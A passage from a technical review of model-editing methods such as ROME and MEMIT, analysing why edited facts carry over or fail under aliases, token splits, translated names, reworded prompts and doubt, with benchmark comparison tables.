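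The paper reports results for the new prefixes alone and for both changes together.

| Model | Added sentence | MEMIT | New prefixes | New prefixes and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 90.9 | 92.7 | 92.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Old object | 46.4 | 49.8 | 55.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Word linked to old object | 72.7 | 80.1 | 83.1 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 86.5 | 86.6 | 88.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Old object | 50.5 | 58.8 | 63.0 |
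| Mistral-7B | Word linked to old object | 71.0 | 74.2 | 79.8 |

The new prefixes help more after these sentences than on the original prompt alone, where they add less than 2 points. But they may not help by improving the key. The same prefixes are also used to search for the value, which has to produce "Antarctica" even after a sentence about Europe, and a stronger value would raise the scores with no change in the key. The new method also uses more prefixes than MEMIT's standard code. The penalty acts only on the value, and it accounts for more than half of the gain after the old object in Llama-3-8B.

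No published experiment seems to have varied only the number or variety of the prefixes used to compute the key in ROME or MEMIT and measured how often the edits succeed. The CHED paper varies the number from 6 to 18, but it measures only how much the outputs differ across prefixes. The outputs hardly became more varied as the number of prefixes grew, so the researchers settled on 15.

To test the key alone, an experiment would hold the value fixed and compute the key from one, five, twenty and fifty prefixes, including short openings, long articles and sentences about the old object. The made-up model predicts that the first few prefixes would provide most of the benefit in new contexts, and that "Republic of Slovenia" would gain little from any of them.

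## Testing an edit under aliases and other token splits

Text in front of a name changes the name's key. An alias changes the name itself, so the edited matrix may receive a very different key. Published alias scores for ROME and MEMIT range from 7% to 100%, partly because researchers choose and score the questions differently.

### Three ways a name can change

"Republic of Slovenia" ends in the same tokens as "Slovenia", so "Republic of" acts like a prefix. Unlike ROME's prefixes, which end in a full stop, it forms part of the name. Words in that position often change what the name refers to, and a model has to distinguish Mexico from New Mexico and Guinea from Papua New Guinea. If the words just before a name hardly affected its key, an edit to Slovenia would reach "Republic of Slovenia", but an edit to Mexico would also reach New Mexico.

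*SUIT* compares the keys of two subjects in two contexts, such as a sentence about a news article and one about a committee meeting. Changing only the context moved the key by an average squared distance of about 3.2, while changing only the subject moved it by about 22.6, seven times as much. If "Republic of" behaved like ordinary context, the alias's key should stay fairly close to the original name's key, but the measurement didn't include aliases, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

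Other aliases have a different ending. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the musician Prince, whose full name is Prince Roger Nelson. If an edit gives Prince a new sibling and its key is taken at "Prince", the key probably matches poorly at the last subject token of the full name, which is in "Nelson".

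The edit still has an effect in this case. Later words can't change the vectors at earlier tokens, so "Prince" has the same key in both names if the same text comes before it. The altered matrix therefore adds the change at "Prince" as usual. The answer depends on whether the model uses the information at "Prince" or at "Nelson". In causal tracing, GPT-2 XL relied on the first word of "Mitsubishi Electric", so an early word can be enough to determine the answer.

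This doesn't work in reverse, because an edit to "Prince Roger Nelson" uses a key from the end of the name, and a question about "Prince" never produces that key. It also doesn't help with aliases that have no word in common, such as "Holland" and "the Netherlands", where the edit can work only if the two names happen to produce similar keys.

The same name can also be split into different tokens because of a missing space before "Slovenia", capital letters, a typo or another script. The model then starts from different embeddings, and the name's last token may differ too.

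### Rephrased and shuffled names

Yan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for ten rephrasings of each subject and tested 400 single edits, again counting a success only if the new object ranked first. They also shuffled the tokens of each name, so "Slovenia" might become "ia Sloven". The table gives success rates in percent for half of the altered names, and rates for the other half were within three points.

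| Dataset | Model | Method | Original name | Rephrased | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | Llama-2-7B | ROME | 100.0 | 61.0 | 13.0 |
| CounterFact | Llama-2-7B | MEMIT | 99.3 | 73.3 | 30.0 |
| CounterFact | Mistral-7B | ROME | 99.9 | 71.1 | 14.6 |
| CounterFact | Mistral-7B | MEMIT | 99.7 | 84.0 | 29.0 |
| CounterFact | Qwen2-7B | ROME | 99.6 | 63.2 | 20.0 |
| CounterFact | Qwen2-7B | MEMIT | 99.6 | 75.9 | 31.4 |
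| zsRE | Llama-2-7B | ROME | 92.1 | 44.4 | 4.7 |
| zsRE | Llama-2-7B | MEMIT | 88.5 | 53.7 | 13.0 |
| zsRE | Mistral-7B | ROME | 97.2 | 49.2 | 4.2 |
| zsRE | Mistral-7B | MEMIT | 94.1 | 60.5 | 12.4 |
| zsRE | Qwen2-7B | ROME | 98.3 | 53.8 | 11.0 |
| zsRE | Qwen2-7B | MEMIT | 95.4 | 62.4 | 22.2 |

In Llama-2-7B, rephrasing the subject lowers ROME's score on CounterFact by 39 points, about four times the drop caused by 512 tokens of unrelated text. The mixed keys in ROME's released code don't explain the 39-point drop, because r-ROME scored 58.9% on the same rephrasings.

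MEMIT beats ROME by 12 to 13 points on the rephrased CounterFact names in all three models. Its edits also disturb more facts about other subjects, with specificity about five points lower in each model. So part of its advantage may be that its edits affect more prompts overall, whether or not they are about the edited subject.

Yan and colleagues checked that the unedited model could recall each fact under the subject's original name, but they describe no such check for the rephrasings, which weakens the rephrasing test. If Llama-2-7B doesn't associate one of GPT-4o-mini's phrases with the subject, the edit has little chance of working for that phrase, and the failure reflects the missing association as much as how ROME works.

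The shuffled names are a stress test, not natural respellings. "ia Sloven" doesn't refer to anything, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge, and it is debatable whether a good edit should apply to it. An edit that moved every scrambled version of Slovenia to Antarctica might well be too broad. The test does show that the key depends heavily on the order of the tokens, not just on which tokens are present. It shows little about capitals or typos, which change the tokens themselves and leave the order of the letters mostly intact.

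Yan and colleagues also measured the retrieved fraction for 100 facts at layer 5 of Llama-2-7B. Rephrasing or shuffling the name usually reduced it from 1 to less than 0.4, and sometimes to the level of randomly chosen keys. Yet 61% of ROME's edits still work for rephrased names, which is a little surprising.

ROME's large values may explain part of this. The fractions may also understate how much of the edit the model receives, because they come from the last token of each rephrasing. A phrase such as "Slovenia, a country in the Alps" contains the edited name intact several tokens earlier, so the last token might have an almost unrelated key while the key at "ia" retrieves the whole change.

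The plot of keys for "Slovenia" shows that some rephrasings are close to the original and others are far away. Yan and colleagues report only one success rate for all rephrasings. Separate rates for those that end in the original name, contain it earlier or omit it would show how much the ending matters.

### Why RippleEdits scores are higher

Cohen and colleagues found far fewer failures. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, uses aliases from Wikidata and tests whether an edit carries over to related facts, for example whether a new sibling of Prince also becomes a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson. Alias scores were at least 86.8% for every model and method. In GPT-2 XL, MEMIT scored 92.9% on recent facts and 100% on both randomly chosen facts and facts about popular subjects.

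Unlike Yan and colleagues, they dropped many cases before scoring. They kept an edit only if the edited model gave the new object on the edit's own prompt, and a test question only if the unedited model had answered it correctly. For example, they would drop a question asking which continent "Republic of Slovenia" is in if the unedited model couldn't answer Europe.

For GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and LLaMA-7B, the filter kept 29% to 49% of the questions about recent and random facts, and 71% to 87% of those about popular subjects. Yan and colleagues found that edits to Llama-2-7B failed on rephrased CounterFact names 39% of the time with ROME and 27% with MEMIT. A filter that drops over half the questions could remove all such failures if they occurred on questions the unedited model would have missed. For popular subjects, the filter drops at most 29% of questions, too few to account for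 all of ROME's failures.

Even this probably overstates the filter's effect on aliases. The percentages cover every type of question in RippleEdits, including ones that combine two facts, such as the profession of someone's sibling. Models probably fail those more often than single-fact questions that use an alias.

The scoring in RippleEdits is also more lenient. The edited model may write up to 20 tokens, and the answer passes if any alias of the new object appears among them. An answer that starts with "the" and then gives the new object passes, but it would fail under the rule that Yan and colleagues use.

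The aliases may also be easier. "Prince Roger Nelson" contains the edited name, so the matrix adds the full change at "Prince" even if the key at "Nelson" doesn't match. If many Wikidata aliases are longer versions of the usual name, edits should work on them more often than on aliases that share no words with it. Neither paper reports how many of its aliases contain the original name or share its last token, so it's unclear how much of the gap this explains.

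The subjects' popularity doesn't seem to explain it. Popular subjects in RippleEdits average over 7,000 Wikipedia page views a day and random ones 68, yet MEMIT scored 100% for both in GPT-2 XL.

### Later results on the same benchmark

Later papers have retested ROME and MEMIT on the popular subjects in RippleEdits and report very different alias scores. *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) tested 885 edits, while *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) and *SUIT* each tested 100.

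| Paper | Model | Method | Edits | Alias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | Successful edits only | 100% |
| Scialanga and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | ROME | 885, model reset after each | 52.0% |
| Scialanga and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 885 at once | 7.2% |
| Scialanga and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | ROME | 885, model reset after each | 47.7% |
| Scialanga and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | MEMIT | 885 at once | 42.4% |
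| *SUIT* | Not named | MEMIT | 100 single edits | 13.1% |
| Park and Jo | Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | The 44 of 100 that succeeded | 100% |
| Park and Jo | Qwen2.5-7B | MEMIT | The 99 of 100 that succeeded | 100% |

The 7.2% for MEMIT in GPT-2 XL is probably weak evidence about aliases, because the edits damaged the model in general. Scialanga and colleagues made all 885 edits at once, and the edited model also scored only 3.8% on questions about other properties of the same subjects, even though the edits should not have changed those answers.

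The ROME scores are harder to dismiss because the researchers reset the model after each edit. The filter that Cohen and colleagues used could account for much of the difference in GPT-2 XL. For popular subjects, an average of 722 of 1,000 edits and 71% of the questions passed the filter. If everything it removed counted as a failure, a perfect alias score would become $0.722 \times 0.71$, or about 51%, close to ROME's 52.0%.

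That match may be a coincidence. The 722 is an average over ROME, MEMIT and a third method, and the 71% covers all question types. The same calculation for LLaMA-7B gives 68%, well above ROME's 47.7% in Llama-2-7B, though these are different models.

Results from other methods also suggest that the questions limit the score. Scialanga and colleagues tested methods that leave the weights alone and change the model's internal vectors as it runs. One such method, ActAdd, scored 42.1% in GPT-2 XL and 47.7% in Llama-2-7B. SAKE, the method they propose, scored 54.6% and 53.3%. A mismatch in ROME's keys is unlikely to explain why such different methods also fail on about half the aliases. Scialanga and colleagues suggest that inconsistencies in the dataset explain part of the shortfall across their tests. If so, 52% may be close to the best score a perfect edit could get.

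*SUIT* and the Park and Jo paper each test 100 single edits to popular subjects, but MEMIT's alias score is 13.1% in one and 100% in the other. This is the sharpest conflict because Haewon Park and Yohan Jo worked on both papers.

Park and Jo score only the edits that pass an initial check, and they warn that this makes the results hard to compare. In Llama-3-8B, 44 of the 100 MEMIT edits passed. Counting the other 56 as failures would lower the alias score from 100% to about 44%, which is still more than three times the figure in *SUIT*. Counting failed edits the same way in Qwen2.5-7B would make almost no difference to its score.

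Another score in *SUIT* suggests a damaged model. The preservation test checks whether a subject that gains a new object keeps its old ones, for example whether Prince's real sister is still his sister after the edit adds a brother. An edit that had no effect would leave the old answers unchanged and score well. MEMIT scored 7.4%, while Park and Jo report 100%.

Damage could build up if the model wasn't reset after each edit. In *SUIT*'s main experiment, which makes 1,000 edits in a row, MEMIT's efficacy in Llama-3-8B fell to zero when the edits were made one at a time. But the description of the RippleEdits test leaves out which model was used and whether it was reset. MEMIT also scored 25.6% on questions that combine the new fact with another one, about half the score of the strongest methods, so the model could still answer some questions. The conflict remains unexplained, and 13.1% is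 weak evidence that MEMIT fails on aliases in an otherwise undamaged model.

These results are compatible with the view that a ROME or MEMIT edit usually reaches an alias the model already connects with the same fact, at least under lenient scoring, and that it fails much more often on an arbitrary list of other names. Testing the same aliases with and without the filter, under both scoring rules, would show whether this is right.

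### Aliases combined with other changes

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *UNIEDIT*, a benchmark of 311,000 edits based on Wikidata. Its questions may use an alias of the subject, alone or together with other changes. They may also use an alias of the object, reverse the relation or require several steps of reasoning.

Most methods scored lower when a test combined several changes. For example, they did worse on paraphrases that also used aliases for the subject and object than on paraphrases that kept the original names. They also did worse on questions that combined a subject alias, an object alias, a reversed relation and several steps than on questions with only a subject alias. ROME would struggle with the reversed relation whichever names the question used, because its edits work in only one direction.

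The overall scores cover all kinds of related questions, not only aliases. In GPT-J, ROME raised the score from 33.0% to 45.3%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 51.8% before editing and 51.4% after, so on average the edits didn't help. The scores before editing are high because most of the facts are true and the model may already give the right answers. For the same reason, a correct answer under an alias is weaker evidence that the edit carried over than it would be if the edited fact were false. Chen and colleagues didn't test MEMIT.

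### How a model puts a name together

Whether two names have similar keys depends on how far the model has processed them by the edited layer. At the start, the vector at "ia" is much the same in any name that ends in this token. Once attention has brought in information from "Sloven", the MLPs can respond to the combination and add information that neither piece has alone, such as that the text is about a European country.

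Some names take many more layers to process than others, so no single layer marks the point where every name is complete. Still, an edit at a layer before most of this processing should behave differently from an edit at a layer after it.

A made-up model illustrates the difference. Suppose that the whitened similarity of two names is a mixture of how similar their tokens are, $S$, and how similar their subjects are, $E$:

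$$\text{similarity} = (1-w)\,S + w\,E$$

The weight $w$ is small in the lowest layers and grows as the model assembles the name. Suppose also that "California" ends in the token "ia", and compare four names with "Slovenia":

| Name | $S$ | $E$ | Before assembly ($w = 0.1$) | After assembly ($w = 0.7$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Republic of Slovenia" | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| "Slowenien" (German) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
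| "California" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| "Hungary" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

If an edit needs a similarity of 0.4 to change the answer, the early edit works for "Republic of Slovenia" but misses "Slowenien" and also affects California. The later edit works for both aliases and doesn't affect California, but comes closer to affecting Hungary. Editing later thus reduces confusion between similar-looking names but increases confusion between similar subjects, and an edit made too late no longer changes the answer.

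MEMIT's results fit this pattern. It edits several layers, some of them later than ROME's single layer in models such as Llama-3-8B. It does better than ROME on rephrased names and worse on the neighbouring facts in CounterFact. But a stronger edit would produce the same two effects, so these results don't prove that the choice of layers is responsible.

The keys at layer 5 of Llama-2-7B already reflect more than spelling. When Yan and colleagues searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for unrelated keys that resembled those of edited subjects, the closest match for the BMW Z3 was a passage ending in "Toyota Celica". For the American football player Emmitt Smith, it was a list of baseball pitchers. The matched names have almost no spelling in common, so the keys must already encode roughly what kind of thing each name refers to.

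That makes the low similarity of many rephrasings more puzzling. If a BMW can resemble a Toyota at this layer, two names for the same car ought to resemble each other at least as much. Perhaps only the best-known aliases do. Aliases may also never fully converge. A model can learn from its training text that both the Netherlands and Holland are in Europe and store the two facts under different keys, without representing the two names in the same way. In that case, $E$ would stay low for some aliases in every layer, and editing a later layer wouldn't help. Yan and colleagues measured only one layer, but measuring the similarity of aliases layer by layer would distinguish slow assembly from separate storage.

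### Why the ending matters even when the order of reading doesn't

In GPT-style models, the last token of a name is the first place where the whole name is available, which might be the only reason to edit there. This can be tested in masked diffusion language models, which fill in blanked-out tokens instead of always predicting the next one. In these models, every token can receive information from the whole text, including later words, so the first token of a name could represent the name as well as the last.

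Park and Jo compared edits at different tokens in three such models, using 100 CounterFact facts.

| Model | First subject token | Last subject token | First token after the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-1.5 | 68% | 95% | 41% |
| DiffuLLaMA | 65% | 96% | 33% |
| DiffuGPT-m | 62% | 91% | 65% |

The last subject token was best in all three. DiffuLLaMA and DiffuGPT-m started from the weights of ordinary language models and may have inherited the pattern. But LLaDA-1.5 is a further-trained version of LLaDA, which was trained from scratch as a diffusion model. Diffusion models therefore seem to gather information about a name at its last token even when the architecture doesn't force them to, so edits to these models are also likely to miss aliases with different endings.

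Edits at the first token still succeed surprisingly often, at rates above 60%. If ordinary models behave similarly when an edit takes effect at an early part of a longer name, many edits to "Prince" should carry over to "Prince Roger Nelson".

### The same name in different tokens

The model of assembly gives rough predictions for respellings. "SLOVENIA" probably splits into different tokens with a different ending, so an early edit should miss it. A typo near the start, as in "Slovvenia", may leave the last token unchanged, in which case the name would behave somewhat like an alias with the same ending. In both cases a later edit should do better, provided the language model recognizes the name.

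Adding or removing the space before a name is the least visible change and perhaps the most common. GPT-2's tokenizer may split "Slovenia" differently after an opening quotation mark, where there is no space, than in the middle of a sentence. Nearly all the texts that ROME averages over have a space before the name. MEMIT gives more weight to the original prompt, which has no space there, so its edits should work better when the space is missing.

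None of the tests described so far isolates the effect of the token split. Yan and colleagues change the wording of the name or the order of its tokens, and RippleEdits and UNIEDIT have no separate category for spelling. The closest evidence is that some edits in GPT-2 XL work only when other text comes first, but the change of position probably matters far more there than the added space.

A direct test would be simple, because a model can be given tokens instead of text. After editing "Slovenia" under its usual split, "Sloven" and "ia", one could enter it as "Slov" and "enia" and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. One should first check that the unedited model still answers "Europe" with the unusual split. If it does and the edit then fails, the split alone is responsible. Recording the key at the last token in each layer would also show whether the keys for the two splits converge,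 and at which layer.

Testing an edit on two token splits of the same name, such as "Slovenia", would isolate the effect of tokenization better than any alias test, because the splits differ only in their tokens. Two aliases can also differ in meaning, familiarity and length, and a language model may have learned different facts about each.

### Names in other languages

Names in other languages combine these problems. The Spanish "Eslovenia" ends in the same letters as the English "Slovenia", but the German "Slowenien" doesn't, and the Russian "Словения" probably shares no tokens with it. A model trained on several languages may form similar representations of all these names in later layers, or it may store facts separately for each name.

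The English-language benchmarks hardly cover this. *UNIEDIT* is only in English. Cohen and colleagues checked 200 RippleEdits questions by hand and judged 98.5% of them grammatical. The other three contained names in another language.

Benchmarks such as BabelEdits and CLM-Bench test edits across languages, but a fully translated prompt changes more than the name. For "Slowenien gehört zum Kontinent", the model also has to process the relation in German and produce "Antarktis". ROME's search for the value raises the probability of only the English word "Antarctica". A German prompt could retrieve the full change and still fail because the later layers don't turn it into the German word.

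One way to separate the two is to change only the name, as in "Slowenien belongs to the continent of". In a GPT-style model, this prompt has exactly the same key at the end of "Slowenien" as the fully German one. If the edited model answers the mixed prompt with "Antarctica" but doesn't answer the German prompt with "Antarktis", the key was good enough and the failure lies in the relation or the answer. If the model answers the mixed prompt with "Europe" both before and after the edit, a mismatch between the keys is the most likely cause.

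## Testing an edit under reworded prompts

A paraphrase keeps the subject's name and changes the words around it. In GPT-style models, only the words before the name can change its key. "Slovenia belongs to the continent of" and "Slovenia is a country on the continent of" therefore produce the same key at "ia", the name's last token, and retrieve the same vector. If a ROME edit works for the first prompt but fails for the second, the fault must lie either in that vector, which may suit only one wording, or in how later layers turn it into an answer (the readout). The same holds for MEMIT at every layer it edits, but not for masked diffusion models, where later words can also change the key.

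Later words can change a great deal without breaking an edit. In one sample from Meng and colleagues, ROME made the ice hockey player Marián Hossa a baseball player, and GPT-2 XL completed "Marián Hossa's greatest weakness is" by saying that he lacked a good fastball. Another sample went less well. After an edit that made Garth Knox a native of Frankfurt, GPT-J wrote that his parents came from Frankfurt but that he "was born and raised in Hanover". Knox's name opens that text. If it also opened the edit prompt, as seems likely, the model retrieved the same vector in both cases and the readout failed. (The model samples its text at random, so another run might have ended differently.)

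### Telling a missed key from a failed readout

When a failing prompt changes the wording on both sides of the name, the retrieved fraction $f(k)$ helps to separate the two causes, where $k$ is the key at the prompt's last subject token. If $f(k)$ is near 0, the key retrieved almost none of the inserted change. If it is near 1, the model received the change and the readout failed. For MEMIT, each edited layer has its own fraction, and the keys have to come from the edited model because each layer's edit alters the keys in the layers above it.

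Fractions in between are harder to interpret, because some wordings need more of the change than others. One can measure the need directly. Run the failing prompt through the unedited model, add a share $g$ of the inserted change to the MLP's output at the last subject token, and raise $g$ until "Antarctica" ranks first. The edit should work if $f(k)$ is at least as large as that $g$. Here are some made-up values for an edit that uses the bare key:

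| Prompt | Fraction retrieved | Fraction needed | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Slovenia belongs to the continent of" | 1 | 0.4 | Antarctica |
| "Slovenia is a country on the continent of" | 1 | 1.3 | Europe |
| "The continent on which Slovenia lies is" | 0.7 | 0.5 | Antarctica |
| "Which continent is Slovenia on? It is on" | 0.3 | 0.5 | Europe |

The second prompt fails even though its key matches perfectly, so a better key could not help. A different value might help, for example one that the search had tested on several wordings of the question. The fourth prompt fails because of its key. A prompt can also have both problems, and then fixing only one does not change the output.

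### What CounterFact's paraphrases change

In the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues describe CounterFact's paraphrases as samples from ParaRel, a collection of handwritten templates for each relation. The record they print fits this description because it lists "Gazi University is headquartered in" as a paraphrase, with no text before it.

In the released data, however, unrelated text comes before the paraphrases, as Hase and colleagues noted, and much of it is fragments of web pages, such as "Initially and are zero and is false." For the film *The Icelandic Dream*, the edit prompt is "The original language of The Icelandic Dream was". One paraphrase changes "was" to "is" and puts a range of page numbers in front, so it tests added text much more than rewording. For Lyon, the edit prompt is "What is the twin city of Lyon? It is", and one paraphrase is an unrelated sentence followed by "Lyon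 is a twin city of", so it tests both added text and rewording.

A failure on these prompts can therefore come from the key or from the readout. A test of the readout alone would keep the text before the name the same as in the edit prompt and change only the text after it. None of the paraphrase scores below separates these two causes.

### Why paraphrase scores range from 42% to 99%

Meng and colleagues report that ROME succeeds on 96.4% of CounterFact paraphrases in GPT-2 XL. This best-known score uses the lenient rule, which only requires the new object to be more probable than the old one. The unedited model already passes 24.7% of these prompts. After the edit, the new object's probability exceeds the old one's by an average of 62.7 percentage points on paraphrases, compared with 97.9 on the edit prompts, so the edit is a good deal weaker on paraphrases despite the high success rate.

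Later papers report much lower scores. Yan and colleagues require the new object to rank first. In *The Fall of ROME*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested C-ROME, their version of ROME with consistent keys. They took their metrics from a survey of editing methods and didn't state the scoring rule. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) tested 120 edits from the EasyEdit toolkit's version of CounterFact.

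| Paper | Model | Method | Paraphrase score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | ROME | 96.4% |
| Gupta and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | r-ROME | 95.8% |
| Cao and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | ROME | 80% |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | C-ROME | 41.9% |
| Gupta and colleagues | GPT-J | r-ROME | 99.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-J | C-ROME | 50.0% |
| Cao and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | ROME | 81% |
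| Yan and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | ROME | 63.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | C-ROME | 46.7% |

The scores from Yang and colleagues are for ordinary facts and leave out those that made the released code collapse.

r-ROME and C-ROME are the same correction under two names, but the two teams' scores for it differ by 54 points in GPT-2 XL and 49 in GPT-J. Gupta and colleagues used the lenient comparison, which probably explains only part of the gap. In their GPT-J tests, the new object's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 71 points, so it averaged at least 71%. If the new object ranked first on only half of those prompts, its probability would need to average about 42% on the other half without ever exceeding 50%. That is possible but strange, so the paraphrases, the sample of facts or some stricter criterion probably also contributed.

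The spread within Llama-2-7B also suggests that the choice of prompts matters a lot. Yan and colleagues analyzed rewordings using a set of prompts that Patil and colleagues released in 2023, rather than CounterFact's own paraphrases. Their 63.8% therefore differs from the 96.4% in model, prompts and rule. A strict rule can still give a high score. On zsRE, where the right answer has to rank first, Meng and colleagues report 88.1% on paraphrases in GPT-2 XL.

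Some recent papers, including *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), still use the lenient rule. To compare a new method's score with an old one, readers need to know the rule and the source of the prompts behind each score.

Two results from Yan and colleagues hint that many reworded prompts fail because of the readout. In Llama-2-7B, ROME lost about 10 points when 512 tokens of unrelated text came before the prompt, and 36 when the prompt was reworded. The long text changes the key considerably but leaves the question as it was. This isn't conclusive, because words right next to the name might change the key more than distant text does. Yan and colleagues also trained an adapter that moves a subject's keys towards the edited key. It raised ROME's success by 12.9 points on rephrased names that weren't in its training data, but by only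 3.1 points on reworded prompts. The second gain would probably be larger if most reworded prompts failed because of the key.

### Statements, questions and instructions

Researchers usually write an edit as a statement, while users ask questions and give instructions. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) found that this difference matters when an edit changes several facts about one subject, such as Apple's chief executive and its headquarters. These facts share a key, so MEMIT-Merge, a variant of MEMIT, searches for a single value that produces all the new answers.

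In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MEMIT-Merge succeeded on 99.2% of the edited statements but only 75.5% of the queries phrased as instructions. The unedited model answered 26.0% of those queries as the edits required. A typical query is an instruction to answer without explanation, followed by the question "Who is the CEO of Apple?" Most of the new words come before the name "Apple" and can change its key.

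Liu and colleagues explain the drop by comparing two lengths. The activation deviation $D$ is how far the inserted output moves when the key comes from the query instead of the statement. The tolerance radius $R$ is how much random noise one can add to the value before the model stops giving the new answer reliably. They propose that an edit still works under a new form of prompt only if $D \leq R$.

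For a single ROME edit, the deviation has a simple relation to the retrieved fraction. If $k_o$ is the edited key, $\tilde k$ the query's key and $r$ the inserted change, then

$$D = \lVert \Delta\tilde k - \Delta k_o \rVert = \lvert 1 - f(\tilde k)\rvert\,\lVert r \rVert$$

so $D$ is the length of the part of the change that goes missing (or, for a fraction above 1, the excess). The averages they measured are:

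| Model | $R$, one fact | $R$, several facts | $D$, standard update | $D$, without the covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 92.9 | 23.3 | 26.1 | 17.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10.2 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

The tolerance shrinks when one value has to produce the right answers for several facts. The gradients for different relations were almost perpendicular, so few vectors work for all of the facts, and a small disturbance is enough to make one of the answers wrong.

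The researchers attribute the deviation to the covariance matrix $C$. In Qwen, the raw keys for the statement, the question and the instruction were similar, with cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.92. But the standard update uses $C^{-1}$, which magnifies the differences between them in directions where ordinary keys are small. Replacing $C$ with the identity matrix lowered the deviation in both models.

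The measurements support this better than the derivation does. The appendix assumes that the difference between the two keys, $\delta = \tilde k - k_o$, is perpendicular to the edited key after whitening, and from this it concludes that $C^{-1}$ makes the deviation large. But for one key,

$$f(\tilde k) = 1 + \frac{k_o^T C^{-1}\delta}{k_o^T C^{-1}k_o}$$

If the difference were perpendicular to the edited key, the fraction would stay at 1 and the deviation would be zero. The real differences must therefore have a component along that key.

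Comparing $D$ with $R$ is also inexact. The noise in $R$ points in random directions, while a fall in the retrieved fraction reduces the part of the output that produces the new answer, so a loss of a given length probably does more harm than noise of the same length. Liu and colleagues also measured $R$ on prompts in the original form, so it doesn't include any trouble that a new question causes for the readout.

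The paper's method, RoSE, drops the covariance and searches for the value using eight templates per relation, in several forms. The second change helps the readout directly because the value has to work after varied wordings. RoSE raised success on instructed queries from 75.5% to 86.7% in Qwen and from 75.1% to 87.3% in Llama, and removing either change made it worse. Accuracy on unrelated facts stayed within about half a point of MEMIT-Merge's. Very similar subjects remain a problem under both methods. After an edit stating that Elon Musk released the iPhone 16, both edited models also connected the iPhone 11 with Tesla.

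Edits may be even less likely to work when a statement is reworded as another statement. On these paraphrases, MEMIT-Merge scored 55.6% and RoSE 60.6% in Qwen, well below their scores on instructed queries. Facts from long conversations were even harder. On 893 questions about seven conversations, Qwen's F1 score, which measures word overlap between its answers and the correct ones, rose from 11.3% before editing to 15.9% with MEMIT-Merge and 21.9% with RoSE.

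A single edit to Slovenia can still work when someone asks a question. Liu and colleagues argue that isolated edits usually survive because their tolerance is so large. They attribute this to overfitting, where the model tends to produce the new answer whenever the subject comes up. Such an edit would hold for "Which continent is Slovenia on?" but might also put Antarctica into answers about Slovenia's capital.

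### Prompts that cast doubt on the new answer

In another kind of rewording, the user challenges the edited fact, for example by asking whether the model is really sure that Slovenia is in Antarctica. Ma and colleagues introduced two tests of this kind in 2024, and Cao and colleagues reran them on their 120 edits.

| Model | Method | Edit prompt | First doubt test | Second doubt test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
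| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100% | 36% | 7% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 81% | 25% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | ROME | 100% | 3% | 41% |
| Llama-2-7B | MEMIT | 100% | 12% | 54% |

ROME works on every edit prompt but loses most of its edits under doubt. The first test is easier than the second for GPT-2 XL but harder for Llama-2-7B, so neither has a fixed difficulty. In Llama-2-7B, fine-tuning succeeded on only 45% of the edit prompts but scored 66% on the second test, so a model can evidently pass that test without having learned the new fact.

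Doubt in the prompt doesn't by itself force a model back to the old answer. SAKE and the paper's own method, MEGA, which both shift the model's internal vectors in later layers, scored between 92% and 100% on both tests in both models. They first detect whether a prompt concerns the edited fact, so they don't depend on a matching key in the edited MLP. They also act so late that little of the normal readout remains. Their success is therefore compatible with either cause of ROME's failures, a mismatched key or a change in the readout. Computing the retrieved fraction on prompts that express doubt would help distinguish the two. If the doubt comes only after the name, the key can't be responsible.

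### Prompts without the subject's name

Suppose an edit makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and someone then asks it to name a famous tower in Rome. The prompt doesn't contain the tower's name, so no token in it produces the edited key, and the model will most likely answer as it did before. Meng and colleagues acknowledge this limit, calling ROME's edits directional.

Using a pronoun for the subject is a milder case. In "Slovenia has two million inhabitants. It belongs to the continent of", the name comes first, and its last token, "ia", retrieves the inserted change as usual. Later layers then have to connect "It" with Slovenia and carry the information to the end of the prompt, so this prompt tests the readout.

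Descriptions of the subject are harder. In "The country whose capital is Ljubljana belongs to the continent of", the model may well infer that the country is Slovenia, but it does so at "Ljubljana" or a later token, and possibly in a layer above the edited one. The edited matrix receives a key for Ljubljana, and there is no particular reason for that key to resemble the one for Slovenia.

The RippleEdits benchmark has a similar test, in which the question refers to the subject through another fact, such as asking for the siblings of the founder of Prince's record label. Cao and colleagues ran it on edits to popular subjects. ROME scored 0% in GPT-2 XL and 4% in Llama-2-7B, and MEMIT scored 0% and 3%, although ROME had succeeded on at least 96% of the edit prompts. Some of these failures may reflect the models' general weakness at combining two facts, but MEGA scored 45% and 25%, so some of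 the questions could be answered.

Such questions also help explain why ROME failed to raise Llama-3.1-8B's overall score on UNIEDIT, which stayed at about 51%. Chen and colleagues build each question from a chain of Wikidata facts that includes the edited one, and the answer can be any suitable item in the chain. The score therefore mixes missed keys, failed readouts and questions that never produce the key. It is evidence that edits spread poorly to related questions, but it doesn't measure how well they carry over to paraphrases.

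### Whether an edit overwrites the old fact or suppresses it

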